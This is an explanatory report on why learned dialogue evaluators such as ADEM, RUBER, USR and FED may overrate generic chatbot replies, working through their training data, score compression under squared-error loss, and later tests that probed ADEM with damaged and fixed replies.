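# Why learned dialogue evaluators score generic replies too well

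## What learned dialogue evaluators are and what counts as a generic reply

A learned dialogue evaluator is a model that takes a conversation and a proposed next reply and returns a number for how good the reply is. Chatbot researchers want such evaluators because paying people to rate replies is too slow and expensive to repeat for every version of a system. This report focuses mainly on ADEM, RUBER, USR and FED, which appeared between 2017 and 2020. Critics suspect that all four score generic replies too well, meaning bland replies that would fit almost any conversation.

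All four target open-domain dialogue, which is conversation without a set task. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) contrasts this social chat with task-oriented dialogue, where a system books a restaurant or schedules a meeting. Developers can count how many bookings succeed, but chat has no comparable outcome to count, so they have to judge the quality of the replies.

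Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* in which one friend asks another what to do tonight, and the other suggests seeing a movie. Those two turns are the context. A dialogue model proposes "Nah, let's do something active", which is the candidate reply. The reference reply is the human reply on record, an enthusiastic remark about a film on Turing, and either reply would be appropriate.

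### Why word overlap fails

Researchers at first borrowed their scores from machine translation. The most common one, BLEU, counts how many of the candidate's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and lowers the score if the candidate is too short. A given sentence has few good translations, so a good one tends to share words with the reference. The range of good replies in conversation is far wider. The two replies about the evening have no words in common, so BLEU gives the candidate a score of zero.

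BLEU also ignores the context. Lowe and colleagues point out that if the context had been a question about good recent movies, the proposal to do something active would make no sense, while the Turing remark would still fit. The BLEU score would be the same with either context.

In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) compared nine automatic scores with human ratings. They asked 25 volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5, with five replies to each of 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from a forum for technical help with Ubuntu. On a correlation scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, BLEU-4 (the usual version, which counts sequences of up to four words) reached 0.34 on Twitter and 0.12 on Ubuntu. None of the nine scores had a statistically significant correlation on Ubuntu. The 0.34 is probably too high, since only four replies scored above one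 in a billion and a smoothing constant determined the ranking of the rest. When Lowe and colleagues later repeated the comparison on 4,104 Twitter replies, BLEU-4's correlation was 0.05.

Gao and colleagues object that this is a harsh test, because BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, and it correlates poorly with human judgement on single sentences in translation too. They cite earlier work on dialogue in which the correlation between overlap scores and human judgement rose from about 0.1 for single replies to nearly 0.5 for batches of 100. Overlap scores may therefore still be somewhat useful for comparing two systems, but they remain close to useless for judging single replies, and a bias towards generic replies concerns how single replies score.

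Liu and colleagues suggested training an evaluator either to distinguish human replies from model replies or to predict human ratings. They cautioned that judging replies may be no easier to learn than writing them.

### Three ways to build an evaluator

ADEM, which Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes the context, the candidate reply and a reference reply, and learns to predict the 1-to-5 score that a crowdworker gave the candidate. In *RUBER*, Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017) trained a network to score the actual reply above a random negative, a reply taken from another conversation, and combined the result with a measure of similarity to the reference. FED, from Mehri and Eskenazi's *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020), estimates quality from how likely a pretrained chatbot is to follow the candidate with praise or with a complaint such as "That's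 really boring".

USR (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) spans more than one of these categories. It combines a language model's likelihood for the reply with classifiers that separate real replies from random ones, and sets the weights with a regression on human ratings. USR and FED are reference-free, meaning they need only the context and the candidate reply. ADEM and RUBER also use the reference reply.

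FED is a "learned" evaluator only in a loose sense, because nobody trained it to score dialogue. It uses DialoGPT, a chatbot that learned to continue conversations from 147 million Reddit exchanges. Mehri and Eskenazi used DialoGPT without further training, wrote the follow-up remarks by hand, and adjusted them slightly on ten conversations. If FED favours generic replies, the cause would have to lie in DialoGPT or in the choice of remarks, since FED had no training as a scorer that biased human ratings or badly chosen negatives could have affected.

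### How researchers validate an evaluator

The standard way to check an evaluator is to collect human ratings for a set of replies, run the evaluator on the same replies, and compute the correlation between the two lists of scores. Most papers report both Pearson and Spearman correlation. Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it measures how close their relation is to a straight line. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the scores' ranks, so it measures only how similarly the two lists order the replies.

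For single replies, the papers report moderate Spearman correlations with overall human ratings: 0.43 for ADEM, 0.45 to 0.49 for RUBER depending on the dialogue system, 0.42 for USR on the Topical-Chat dataset, and 0.21 for FED. These figures can't be used to rank the evaluators because they come from different replies and raters. The ceiling for each figure is how well the human raters agreed with one another. Tao and colleagues' raters correlated with one another at just under 0.5 on average, so RUBER came close to human agreement on that data. The raters for USR agreed at about 0.72, well above what USR achieved.

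Papers often also report the system-level correlation, which is much higher. To calculate it, researchers average the evaluator's scores and the human scores for each system's replies, then correlate the two sets of averages. ADEM has a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.95, but this was calculated from only four sources of replies, one of them human. An average over hundreds of replies can be accurate even if the evaluator badly misjudges one type of reply.

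The same can happen with single replies, as an invented case shows. Suppose raters and an evaluator score five replies to the suggestion of a movie, both on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Reply | Raters | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure, is the Turing film still on?" | 5 | 3.2 |
| "I'd rather go climbing." | 4 | 3.1 |
| "I don't know." | 3 | 3.3 |
| "Movies have got longer." | 2 | 3.0 |
| "My printer is out of ink." | 1 | 2.9 |

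The evaluator ranks "I don't know" first instead of third but puts the other four replies in the right order. With no ties, Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of replies and d is the difference between a reply's two ranks. The top two replies each drop one place and the generic one rises two, so the squared differences add up to 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Pearson correlation is also 0.7, because the scores in each column are evenly spaced. Both are higher than any of the published reply-level figures above, even though the evaluator ranks the generic reply first.

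Overscoring a generic reply lowers the correlation less in a larger test set. If an evaluator ranks 100 replies perfectly except for moving one generic reply from 50th place to first, the Spearman correlation falls only to 0.985. Even a high correlation on a test set with few generic replies is therefore very little evidence of how the evaluator treats them.

### What makes a reply generic

A generic reply is fluent and would be acceptable in very many contexts. The stock example is "I don't know", which Gao and colleagues note is plausible after almost any question. Dialogue models produce many such replies. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards replies that are probable given the context, and some replies are probable in any context.

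Pointwise mutual information makes the idea more exact. It is the logarithm of p(reply | context) / p(reply), the ratio of a reply's probability in this context to its probability overall. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 1 in 50 after the movie suggestion and 1 in 100 overall. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is about 0.7. The question about the Turing film might have a probability of 1 in 100,000 in this context and 1 in 10 million overall, which gives a ratio of 100 and a logarithm of about 4.6. The generic reply is therefore far more probable than the question but has lower mutual information with the context. An irrelevant reply, such as the one about the printer, has a negative value because it is less likely in this context than overall.

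Generic replies are easy to confuse with short ones. Lowe and colleagues note that shorter replies are often more generic, but the overlap is far from complete. One of their Twitter contexts ends by asking whether the oysters were worth the wait, and the human rater gave the candidate "they were!" a 5. That reply is only two words long, but it is specific because it would make no sense after most other questions. A long reply can also be generic, for example if it goes on at length about not being sure.

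A fixed reply is a single sentence that a system returns whatever the context, and it may or may not be generic. In the USR paper, Mehri and Eskenazi joined the ten most common tokens in Topical-Chat into one string and submitted it as every reply. It beat a trained dialogue model by 3.6 points on F-1, another word-overlap score. No one would accept that string as a reply to anything, so the result exposes a flaw in F-1 but doesn't show that F-1 favors generic replies. A high score for a fixed "I don't know" would be evidence that it does.

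Irrelevance is also a different fault from being generic. The instructions for USR's raters have separate questions for keeping to the context and for being interesting. A remark about a Soviet spacecraft on Venus, given in answer to a question about star signs, gets the lowest mark for context. The reply "thats true . i agree ." gets the lowest mark for interest, though it would be relevant after many statements.

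How low a generic reply should score depends on what the raters were judging. Liu and colleagues, and Lowe and colleagues for ADEM, asked raters how appropriate each reply was, and "I don't know" can fairly earn a high score for appropriateness. The raters for FED judged, among other things, whether each reply was generic or specific to the conversation. An evaluator that matches appropriateness ratings perfectly may give high scores to generic replies and still do what its designers trained it to do.

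### Three claims that need separate evidence

The complaint that learned evaluators score generic replies too well combines three claims. One is score compression, which means that the evaluator's scores vary much less than human ratings of the same replies. Supporting this claim requires comparing the two standard deviations on a common scale. This is simple for ADEM, which predicts ratings from 1 to 5. FED returns sums and differences of log-probabilities, which must first be converted to the raters' scale.

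Another claim is that evaluators don't penalize generic replies. One can test this by replacing good, specific replies with a generic one in many contexts and checking whether human ratings fall while the evaluator's scores stay about the same. The test needs human ratings because, if the raters don't mark the generic reply down either, the evaluator's scores only match theirs.

The strongest claim is that evaluators prefer generic replies. This requires generic replies to score higher, on average over many contexts, than specific replies that people rate as better. Evidence of such a preference also supports the weaker claim that evaluators fail to penalize generic replies, but a tie between generic and specific replies supports only the weaker claim.

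Designers of learned evaluators disagree about how their models will score generic replies. Lowe and colleagues concede that people often give generic replies high scores and that a model trained on those scores will do the same. In the USR paper, Mehri and Eskenazi argue that a classifier trained to separate real replies from random ones should score a generic reply below one that clearly belongs to its context. A generic reply turns up in training both as the real reply and as the random one, so the classifier should learn to give it a probability of around 0.5. Neither paper tests its prediction by substituting generic replies.

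Compression can occur without bias. If the invented evaluator had given the five replies 3.3, 3.2, 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9 in the raters' order, both correlations would be a perfect 1, but the spread would be one tenth as wide as the raters'. Compression also makes the other two claims harder to check, because every difference in score looks small. In the table, "I don't know" scores 0.1 higher than the best reply. The evaluator's whole range is only 0.4, against 4 for the raters, so that 0.1 corresponds to a full point of human rating.

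## How ADEM learns from human ratings

ADEM depends more directly on human judgment than the other three evaluators because it learns from crowdworkers' ratings. If the raters scored generic replies highly, ADEM should learn to do so too. The training method also pushes ADEM's scores towards the middle of the scale, whether or not the raters scored generic replies highly.

### Collecting the ratings

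The dataset has 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations, four for each. Lowe and colleagues wanted replies of every quality, including irrelevant ones, so they used four sources. Two were retrieval systems, which pick an existing reply from a large store. TF-IDF matches words and gives rare words more weight, while the Dual Encoder uses a neural network to select a stored reply that fits. The third source, HRED, is a neural network that generates a reply word by word. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the rest, and these human replies are separate from the reference replies in the Twitter data.

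Crowdworkers then rated the overall quality of each reply from 1 to 5. With a fixed budget, the researchers bought only one rating per reply to cover as many replies as possible. They checked agreement on a small set of shared conversations using kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They dropped workers who failed an attention check or had a kappa below 0.2, and the median kappa for the rest was 0.63.

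The researchers originally planned to ask about more than overall quality. In a preliminary survey, workers also rated how specific each reply was to its context, but agreement between workers was low, with a kappa of only 0.12. A second survey asked how common the reply was, which workers found easier, and kappa rose to 0.31. Workers agreed more on whether a reply was on topic, with a kappa of 0.57, but these ratings correlated so strongly with the overall rating that they added little. The main survey therefore asked only for the overall score. As a result, ADEM's training data has no direct measure of specificity, which distinguishes a reply that belongs to the conversation from an equally appropriate generic one.

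### From text to a score

ADEM starts with an encoder, a network that converts text into a vector (a list of numbers). The encoder comes from VHRED, a variant of HRED that Lowe and colleagues trained to predict the next turn of Twitter conversations. One part of the encoder converts the words of each turn into a vector, and a second part combines these vectors, in order, into one vector for the whole conversation. VHRED uses the conversation vector to predict what comes next, so two texts have similar vectors if similar turns are likely to follow them.

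The encoder produces three vectors of 2,000 numbers each: c for the context, r for the reference reply and r̂ for the candidate reply. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which vectors vary most, then reduces each of them to 50 numbers. ADEM calculates its score from the shortened vectors:

score = (c′M r̂ + r′N r̂ − α) / β

The term c′M r̂ multiplies every number in the context vector by every number in the candidate vector, weights each product by an entry of the matrix M, and adds up the results. The term r′N r̂ does the same for the reference and the candidate, with weights from N. The constants α and β put the scores roughly between 1 and 5 at the start of training.

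Training fits only ADEM's matrices M and N to the ratings. The encoder keeps its weights from VHRED's training. Each matrix has 50 × 50 entries, so training sets 5,000 weights from 2,872 rated replies. Without the reduction to 50 numbers, there would be 8 million weights, far too many for so few ratings. Training minimizes the sum of (score − rating)² over the training replies, plus a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting.

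M and N both start as the identity matrix, so the initial score only measures how similar the candidate's vector is to the other two. This similarity has a Spearman correlation of −0.09 with the test ratings, which makes it useless as a measure of quality. ADEM's ability to tell good replies from bad ones therefore comes almost entirely from training M and N on the ratings.

The formula also shows how ADEM could come to favor generic replies. It can be rewritten as (t′r̂ − α) / β, where t = M′c + N′r. ADEM combines the context and the reference into a target vector t and scores a candidate by how far its vector extends in that direction. If the target vectors for different conversations share a component, any reply whose vector lies along that component will score well in all of them. Unlike pointwise mutual information, ADEM's formula doesn't discount replies that are likely everywhere,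 so a generic reply will score low only if raters marked such replies down.

### How well ADEM predicts ratings

On 616 test replies to conversations not in the training data, ADEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.428 and a Pearson correlation of 0.436 with the human ratings. ADEM therefore accounts for about 19% of the variance in ratings (0.436 squared). ROUGE, the best word-overlap score on the same replies, had a Pearson correlation of 0.147.

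Lowe and colleagues also trained versions of ADEM with only one of the two terms. The version that used only the context had a Pearson correlation of 0.363 with human ratings, and the version that used only the reference had a correlation of 0.360. The two sources therefore overlap a good deal, though using both works better than using either alone.

Researchers would mostly use ADEM to score new dialogue systems, whose replies were not in its training data. To test how well it does this, Lowe and colleagues removed one source at a time from the training set and scored only that source's replies. The Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.216 for the human replies, 0.186 for TF-IDF, 0.151 for HRED and 0.026 for the Dual Encoder. They concluded that ADEM generalizes to every source but the Dual Encoder. This is generous, since the result for HRED was not statistically significant at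 the usual 5% level (p = 0.06).

These figures may be low because ADEM has trouble with unfamiliar systems, or because replies from a single source vary less in quality and are therefore harder to rank. The correlation within each source for an ADEM trained on all four would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't give it. Either way, the HRED result matters most for generic replies, because HRED was the only source that composed its replies by machine, and models of that kind are the ones known for "I don't know". ADEM ranked HRED's replies only slightly better than chance when it hadn't trained on them.

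ADEM's performance on the whole test set dropped most when the researchers left human replies out of the training data. The Spearman correlation fell to 0.292, compared with 0.378 when they removed a random quarter of the data instead. Much of ADEM's success thus seems to depend on training on human replies and the ratings people gave them.

### Short replies and the length correction

Lowe and colleagues noticed that people tend to rate shorter replies higher, because shorter replies are often more generic and so more likely to suit the context. As evidence, they report a Pearson correlation of 0.27 between reply length and rating on the test set.

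The sign of that number contradicts the explanation, because a correlation of +0.27 would mean that longer replies got higher ratings. The supplement repeats that people rank short replies higher, so the authors probably left out a minus sign or reported only the size of the correlation. Another passage in the supplement says that human ratings are roughly independent of length, but its evidence is that replies differing in length from the reference by more than six words got an average rating of 2.70, while those differing by six or fewer got 2.67. This shows that raters don't care whether a reply matches the reference in length, but they could still care about length itself.

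A correlation of 0.27 between reply length and rating is small, accounting for only about 7% of the variance in ratings. But it's larger than the correlation of any word-overlap score on the same test set, including BLEU and ROUGE, even though length can be measured without reading the conversation. An evaluator trained on such data can improve its predictions by favoring short replies.

However, the correlation is weak evidence that raters like generic replies. Human replies received the highest average ratings of the four sources. If they were also the shortest, short replies would have higher ratings simply because more of them came from people. One of ADEM's developers later wrote on ML Retrospectives, a site where researchers reassess their own papers, that the crowdworkers had kept their replies as short as they could. A reply's shortness may therefore be as much a sign that a person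 wrote it as a sign that it is generic.

To stop ADEM from using length, Lowe and colleagues changed how often each reply appeared in training. They sorted the replies into bins by rating and number of words, then drew extra copies from the smaller bins so that each rating had a similar mix of lengths. For example, if 300 of the replies rated 5 are short and 100 are long, drawing each long reply three times as often makes the two groups equal. Once every rating has the same mix, length no longer helps ADEM predict a reply's rating.

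This correction targets length but does not change the ratings. If raters scored generic replies highly at every length, ADEM could still learn to do the same. Repeating the long replies also adds no new examples of good long replies, so ADEM may learn the peculiarities of the few it has.

ADEM still seems somewhat biased toward short replies. Lowe and colleagues rescaled ADEM's scores to match the mean and spread of the human ratings, then picked three random examples of replies that ADEM scored above 4 and a person scored 2 or less. They consider one of the three fairly reasonable and think the rater may have scored it too low. ADEM was plainly wrong about the other two. In a conversation about high-school and college relationships, the reply "king james" got the maximum of 5 from ADEM and a 1 from the rater. After an exchange about emailing someone a letter, "some. some unfortunately"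 got 4.4 from ADEM and a 2 from the rater. Lowe and colleagues suggest that ADEM may have overrated both because they are short. Neither reply fits its conversation, and "king james" would fit very few, so ADEM seems to have scored them highly for being short rather than for being generic.

### Do raters like generic replies?

Lowe and colleagues warn that ADEM will inherit people's liking for generic replies. As support, they cite the overview of a 2016 shared task from NTCIR, an evaluation series in which teams test search and retrieval systems on common data. In the Chinese half of the task, 16 teams built systems that answered posts on the social network Weibo by retrieving comments from a store of 4.6 million. Human assessors graded the retrieved comments.

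*NTCIR-12 Short Text Conversation (STC) Task*, the organizers' poster by Shang, Sakai and colleagues, contains no measurement of how people graded generic comments. It lists comment length and popularity among the properties that still needed analysis. *OKSAT at NTCIR-12 Short Text Conversation Task*, by Sato, Morishita and Shibukawa, describes how one team gave priority to short comments. The team presumably expected short comments to get good grades, but its strategy isn't evidence of what assessors preferred.

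Ji, Lu and Li (2014), two of whom later helped organize the task, made the point more directly in an earlier paper on Weibo comments, *An Information Retrieval Approach to Short Text Conversation*. Their annotators labeled a comment suitable if they couldn't tell whether someone had originally written it for that post. The comment had to be relevant to the post, logically consistent with it, and the right kind of response, such as an answer to a question. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge that these criteria favor short, general comments like "Well said!" and "Nice!". Few such comments reached the annotators, because the researchers had already removed every comment shorter than five Chinese characters, partly for being too general to be interesting.

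The footnote describes the question annotators had to answer, not their taste. If annotators are asked whether a reply could plausibly follow a post, a generic reply passes almost by definition. The same objection applies to the instructions for ADEM's raters, but less clearly, because raters judging "overall quality" can mark down a dull reply.

Raters given stricter instructions grade generic replies differently. For the next round of the Weibo task, Shang, Sakai and colleagues, in *Overview of the NTCIR-13 Short Text Conversation Task*, used grades of 0, 1 and 2. A comment got a 0 if it wasn't fluent or didn't fit the post. To get a 2, it also had to make sense without further background and tell the post's author something new. Their example of a "widely used response" only repeats the opinion in a post about a football match. Under their rules it gets a 1, because it is appropriate but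 adds nothing new. They say the main changes from the previous year were a new fluency requirement and the merging of two criteria for coherence and relevance, so the demand for new information probably applied in 2016 as well. If so, the task that the ADEM paper cites placed generic comments above irrelevant ones but below good specific ones.

The few generic replies in the ADEM paper's examples fit this middle position. The main table includes two that begin with "i'm not sure", and each has a human rating of 3, slightly above the test-set average of about 2.7. In another example, a conversation about the sacking of a Syrian newspaper editor, a rater gave 4 to a rambling reply about not being sure. The paper says that the reply doesn't seem particularly relevant and that ratings are noisy. This example comes from a sample of replies that people had rated 4 or higher, so it can't show how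 raters usually treat generic replies. ADEM gave the reply only 1.2, even after stretching, so it doesn't overrate every generic reply.

### Why squared error narrows the scores

Lowe and colleagues observed that ADEM is too conservative, tending to give scores near the human average. They attribute this to the squared-error loss, which penalizes large errors heavily. Suppose that half the replies of some kind receive a 5 and the other half a 1, and that ADEM cannot tell the two halves apart. If it scores them all 5, its errors are 0 and 4, so the average squared error is 8. If it scores them all 3, every error is 2, so the average squared error is 4. ADEM therefore minimizes its loss by giving every such reply a 3.

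The general result takes two steps. Let y be a rating, f the evaluator's score, and m the average rating of all replies that look the same to the evaluator. In statistics, m is the conditional mean of y given the evaluator's input. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

E[(y − f)²] = E[(y − m)²] + E[(m − f)²]

The cross term disappears because y − m averages zero for any given input. The first term doesn't depend on the evaluator's score f, and the second is smallest when f equals m. The score that minimizes expected squared error is therefore the conditional mean m.

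The next step is to find how widely m varies. A rating is the sum of m and a remainder that is uncorrelated with m, so the covariance of y and m equals the variance of m. Writing SD for standard deviation, the Pearson correlation between the scores and the ratings is

r = Var(m) / (SD(m) × SD(y)) = SD(m) / SD(y)

and so SD(m) = r × SD(y). The scores of an ideal squared-error evaluator spread less than the ratings by a factor equal to its correlation with them.

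The spread of ADEM's scores can be estimated from its correlation of 0.44. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4, about the same as if each rating from 1 to 5 were equally common, the scores should have a standard deviation of 0.44 × 1.4, or about 0.6. If the scores were centered on the average rating of 2.7 and roughly bell-shaped, about two thirds of them would fall between 2.1 and 3.3.

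Some of this compression would remain even in a perfect evaluator, because each rating is one person's opinion and partly noise. If we treat the kappa of 0.63 as the correlation between two raters, an evaluator that gave the average opinion of all possible raters would correlate with a single rating at √0.63, or 0.79, and its scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.1. The rest of the drop, from 1.1 to 0.6, reflects differences between replies that ADEM fails to detect.

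The formula is only approximate for ADEM because ADEM isn't an ideal predictor. An ideal predictor's scores would have the same average as the human ratings, but ADEM's test scores average about 2.0 in one of the ADEM paper's analyses. The penalty on large weights, the fixed constants α and β, and the changed mix of training replies could all pull its scores away from the conditional mean.

Shrinking the scores doesn't change the order of the replies. If every score moves towards 2.7 by the same factor of 0.44, a 5 becomes 3.7, a 4 becomes 3.3 and a 1 becomes 1.95. Both correlations also stay the same, so neither can be used to detect the compression. The compression is easy to undo, and Lowe and colleagues did so when they stretched ADEM's scores for their failure analysis. But stretching can't correct a wrong order, and the reply "king james" still scored 5.

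### How a generic reply can come first

Two example conversations from Lowe and colleagues show the difference between scores that fall in a narrow range and scores that rank replies in the wrong order. One ends with the question about oysters. The other begins with someone asking whether they are out of "twitter jail", a temporary block on posting.

| Conversation | Reply | Human rating | ADEM score |
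|---|---|---|---|
| Oysters | "they were!" | 5 | 3.09 |
| Oysters | "i'm not sure. i just don't know what to do with it." | 3 | 3.41 |
| Oysters | "you wont chug a fuzzy peach navel" | 1 | 1.94 |
| Oysters | A question about a music remix | 1 | 1.64 |
| Twitter jail | "did you tweet too much?" | 5 | 3.19 |
| Twitter jail | "good to see another mac user in the leadership ranks" | 4 | 2.78 |
| Twitter jail | "i'm not sure if i'm going to be able to get it." | 3 | 2.65 |
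| Twitter jail | Sympathy for someone who is unwell | 2 | 2.17 |

In the second conversation, ADEM ranks all four replies in the same order as the rater, with the generic one third. Its scores differ from the ratings only in being compressed, spanning 1.0 point instead of 3. In the oyster conversation, ADEM correctly ranks the two irrelevant replies last, but it scores the generic reply above "they were!", although the rater gave "they were!" two points more.

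The reference reply answered an earlier question in the conversation, about a television appearance, and didn't mention the oysters. ADEM could therefore identify "they were!" as a direct answer only from the context.

An evaluator that can't reliably predict whether a specific reply fits the conversation may rank a generic reply first, even if raters have no special liking for generic replies. Suppose raters always give generic replies a 3, while specific replies get a 5 if they fit and a 1 if they don't. If the evaluator assigns a specific reply probability p of fitting, it will score the reply 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. This exceeds 3 only if p is greater than one half, so a good specific reply will rank below "I don't know" if the evaluator gives it a lower probability of fitting.

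ADEM's training data makes such doubt more likely. Raters gave low average scores to the two retrieval systems, which reused replies people had written for other conversations. Many of these replies are specific but irrelevant, like the one about the fuzzy peach navel. An evaluator with a correlation of 0.44 will often fail to tell them apart from specific replies that fit, so a generic reply that reliably gets a 3 is the safer choice.

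The oyster example is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it or show how often ADEM makes the same mistake. The developer who wrote the retrospective admits that the team cherry-picked the conversations in this table and looked for scores outside the common range of 2 to 3, so ADEM's typical scores are probably even closer together than the ones shown here.

The effect of better training would depend on why generic replies score high. If the cause is uncertainty about specific replies, more data or a better encoder should reduce it, because the evaluator would identify more of the replies that deserve a 5. If raters really do give generic replies 4s and 5s, a more accurate evaluator would match those ratings more closely and score generic replies even higher.

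## What later tests of ADEM found

ADEM's developers never released the human ratings they trained it on. Ryan Lowe, the first author, explained on ML Retrospectives that they had forgotten to tell the crowdworkers the data would become public, so McGill's ethics board wouldn't allow its release. The developers did put the trained weights on GitHub, so outsiders could run ADEM on any conversation, but they couldn't retrain it on the original ratings or check how raters had treated generic replies.

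### Good replies, damaged replies and similar scores

The most detailed test is in *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019). It used three-turn Twitter conversations from a Microsoft Research collection, in which three crowdworkers had rated each final reply and the average was always at least 4 out of 5. Sai and colleagues first gave ADEM the true reply as both the candidate and the reference. This should be the easiest case, since people liked the reply and it matches the reference word for word, but ADEM's scores averaged 2.75, with a standard deviation of 0.34.

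They then replaced the true reply with damaged versions of it, with other text from the conversation or a machine, and with three fixed replies:

| Candidate reply | Mean ADEM score | How often it beat the true reply |
|---|---|---|
| True reply | 2.75 | n/a |
| The context, repeated as a reply | 3.03 | not given |
| Output of a barely trained dialogue model | 2.64 | not given |
| True reply without punctuation | 2.85 | 64% |
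| Words in random order | 2.73 | 47% |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| Nouns, pronouns and verbs only | 2.80 | 57% |
| Nouns only | 2.73 | 51% |
| Random words repeated | 2.70 | 38% |
| "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" | 2.65 | not given |
| "I will do" | 2.69 | not given |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

Sai and colleagues treat the standard deviation of 0.34 as evidence that ADEM compresses its scores into a narrow range, but it is weak evidence by itself because people had rated all of these replies highly, so their ratings can't have varied much either. Sai and colleagues also note that about 70% of the scores lie within one standard deviation of the mean, but that is true of any bell-shaped distribution.

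The damaged replies are better evidence because their quality differed. People gave an average rating of 4.83 to a sample of 150 replies without punctuation, and 2.78 to a sample that kept only nouns, pronouns and verbs. ADEM's averages for these two kinds of reply were 2.85 and 2.80, a difference of 0.05, compared with about two points in the human ratings.

An evaluator trained on squared error can't be expected to give the true replies a 5, the score Sai and colleagues consider ideal. If its correlation with human ratings is 0.44, as ADEM's is, its scores should reflect only about 19% (0.44 squared) of a reply's advantage over the average. For replies that people rate 4.5, which is 1.8 points above the average of 2.7, the expected score is about 3.0. ADEM's 2.75 is lower than that and about what an average reply should get.

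One reason may be that ADEM wasn't trained to give higher scores to candidates that match the reference. The candidate and the reference in its training data were normally different texts, even when people had written both. Sai and colleagues give an example in which someone suggests a movie and the reference reply is "will it rain tonight?". When the candidate was that same sentence, ADEM scored it 2.22, lower than three other sensible replies. Of the six candidates, ADEM gave the highest score, 2.7, to the reference with its words and punctuation in reverse order.

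Sai and colleagues conclude from the results for jumbled and reversed words that ADEM ignores syntax and meaning, which goes a little too far. The scores of reversed replies correlate only 0.52 (Pearson) with those of the originals, so reversing a reply often changes its score, but it raises the score about as often as it lowers it. ADEM's encoder is sensitive to word order, but ADEM hasn't learned that a scrambled sentence is worse than a normal one. It had little opportunity to learn this, since people had written about three quarters of its training replies, including those that the retrieval systems reused.

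### Three fixed replies

In the test most relevant to generic replies, Sai and colleagues submitted each of three fixed replies after every context and compared its scores with those of the true replies. The reply "fantastic! how are you?" averaged 0.43 points more than the true replies and scored higher than them in 86.93% of cases. "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" averaged 0.10 points less than the true replies, and "I will do" averaged 0.06 less.

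The paper doesn't report how often these two replies beat the true reply, but we can estimate it roughly. Assume that their scores have a correlation of 0.34 with the true replies' scores, as the scores of "fantastic! how are you?" do, and that the differences are normally distributed. The standard deviation of the difference is then about 0.39, and "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" would win in about 40% of cases and "I will do" in about 44%. The same method gives 84% for "fantastic! how are you?", close to the reported figure. So both replies probably beat a well-liked human reply about two times in five, even though they score lower on average.

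Whether this penalty is too small depends on how people would have rated these replies, and Sai and colleagues didn't collect those ratings. If people rated the fixed replies at 3, like two of the generic replies in the ADEM paper, and the true ones at 4.5, an evaluator that minimized squared error and had ADEM's correlation with human ratings would score the fixed replies about 0.3 lower than the true ones. ADEM scored them lower by at most a third of that. This supports the claim that ADEM hardly penalizes generic replies, but the evidence covers only two replies and relies on assumed human ratings.

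On ADEM's own narrow scale, however, "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" scored badly. Its average was lower than that of any of the damaged replies, including those with jumbled words, and almost the same as that of the barely trained model's output. Sai and colleagues stopped that model's training after five passes through the data to make sure its replies would be poor. ADEM clearly does not score this reply too well, even though it is the most generic of the three and would be acceptable after almost anything.

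The result for "fantastic! how are you?" shows a strong preference, but not clearly one for generic replies. The sentence suits the start of a conversation and would be odd in the middle of most conversations. Sai and colleagues list all three replies as generic and irrelevant responses, without separating the two faults, and don't explain how they chose them. If they included this one because they had already noticed its high scores, the 87% shows that ADEM has this weakness but not how common such replies are. Repeating the context also beat the true reply on average, even though a repeated context is specific to its conversation.

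### Searching tweets for high scores

Sai and colleagues also looked for the reply that would earn the highest score in each conversation. They used ADEM's weights to calculate how the score changes with each number in the reply's vector, then adjusted the vector until the score reached 4.6 to 4.9. There may be no sentence with exactly that vector, so they searched 470,000 tweets from customer-service conversations for the 400 with the closest vectors. They kept the one that ADEM scored highest for each conversation, and these scores averaged 3.62. When they had ADEM score all 470,000 tweets instead, the highest score for each conversation averaged 3.93 and was never below 3.39.

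The best of so many candidates should score high. In a normal distribution, the largest of 470,000 values is typically about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, which would be a score of 4.4 given ADEM's mean and standard deviation. The human ratings are more damaging. On a sample of 250 conversations, annotators gave ADEM's top choices an average of 1.9. Sai and colleagues also planned to have annotators rank ADEM's top five tweets for each conversation, but most of the tweets were so bad that the annotators had no preference among them. Some of the 470,000 should still have fit, even though customer-service tweets aren't the best source of small talk.

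In one conversation, where a person says they are getting over a cold, ADEM scored the true reply, which wishes them better, at 2.9 and an offer of something autographed at 3.9. In another, about when someone will finish high school, "better safe than sorry!" got 3.56, against 2.4 for the true reply. The annotators gave both tweets a 1. The second is a stock phrase, but the autograph offer is specific to some other conversation. Sai and colleagues don't report how many of the winning tweets were generic, or whether the same tweets kept winning. Their search found a wrong reply that ADEM scored highly for every conversation they tried, which would matter to anyone training a dialogue model against it, but it doesn't show that generic replies are the main kind of wrong reply that ADEM overrates.

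### Does the crowding of vectors explain the narrow scores?

Sai and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for ADEM's narrow scores. It relies on conicity, a measure of how closely a set of vectors point the same way. For each vector v in a set V, one takes the cosine of the angle between v and the set's mean vector v̄, and then averages these cosines:

conicity(V) = (1 / |V|) × Σ cos(v, v̄)

Conicity is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are spread evenly in all directions. ADEM's vectors for 200,000 Twitter replies had a conicity of 0.59.

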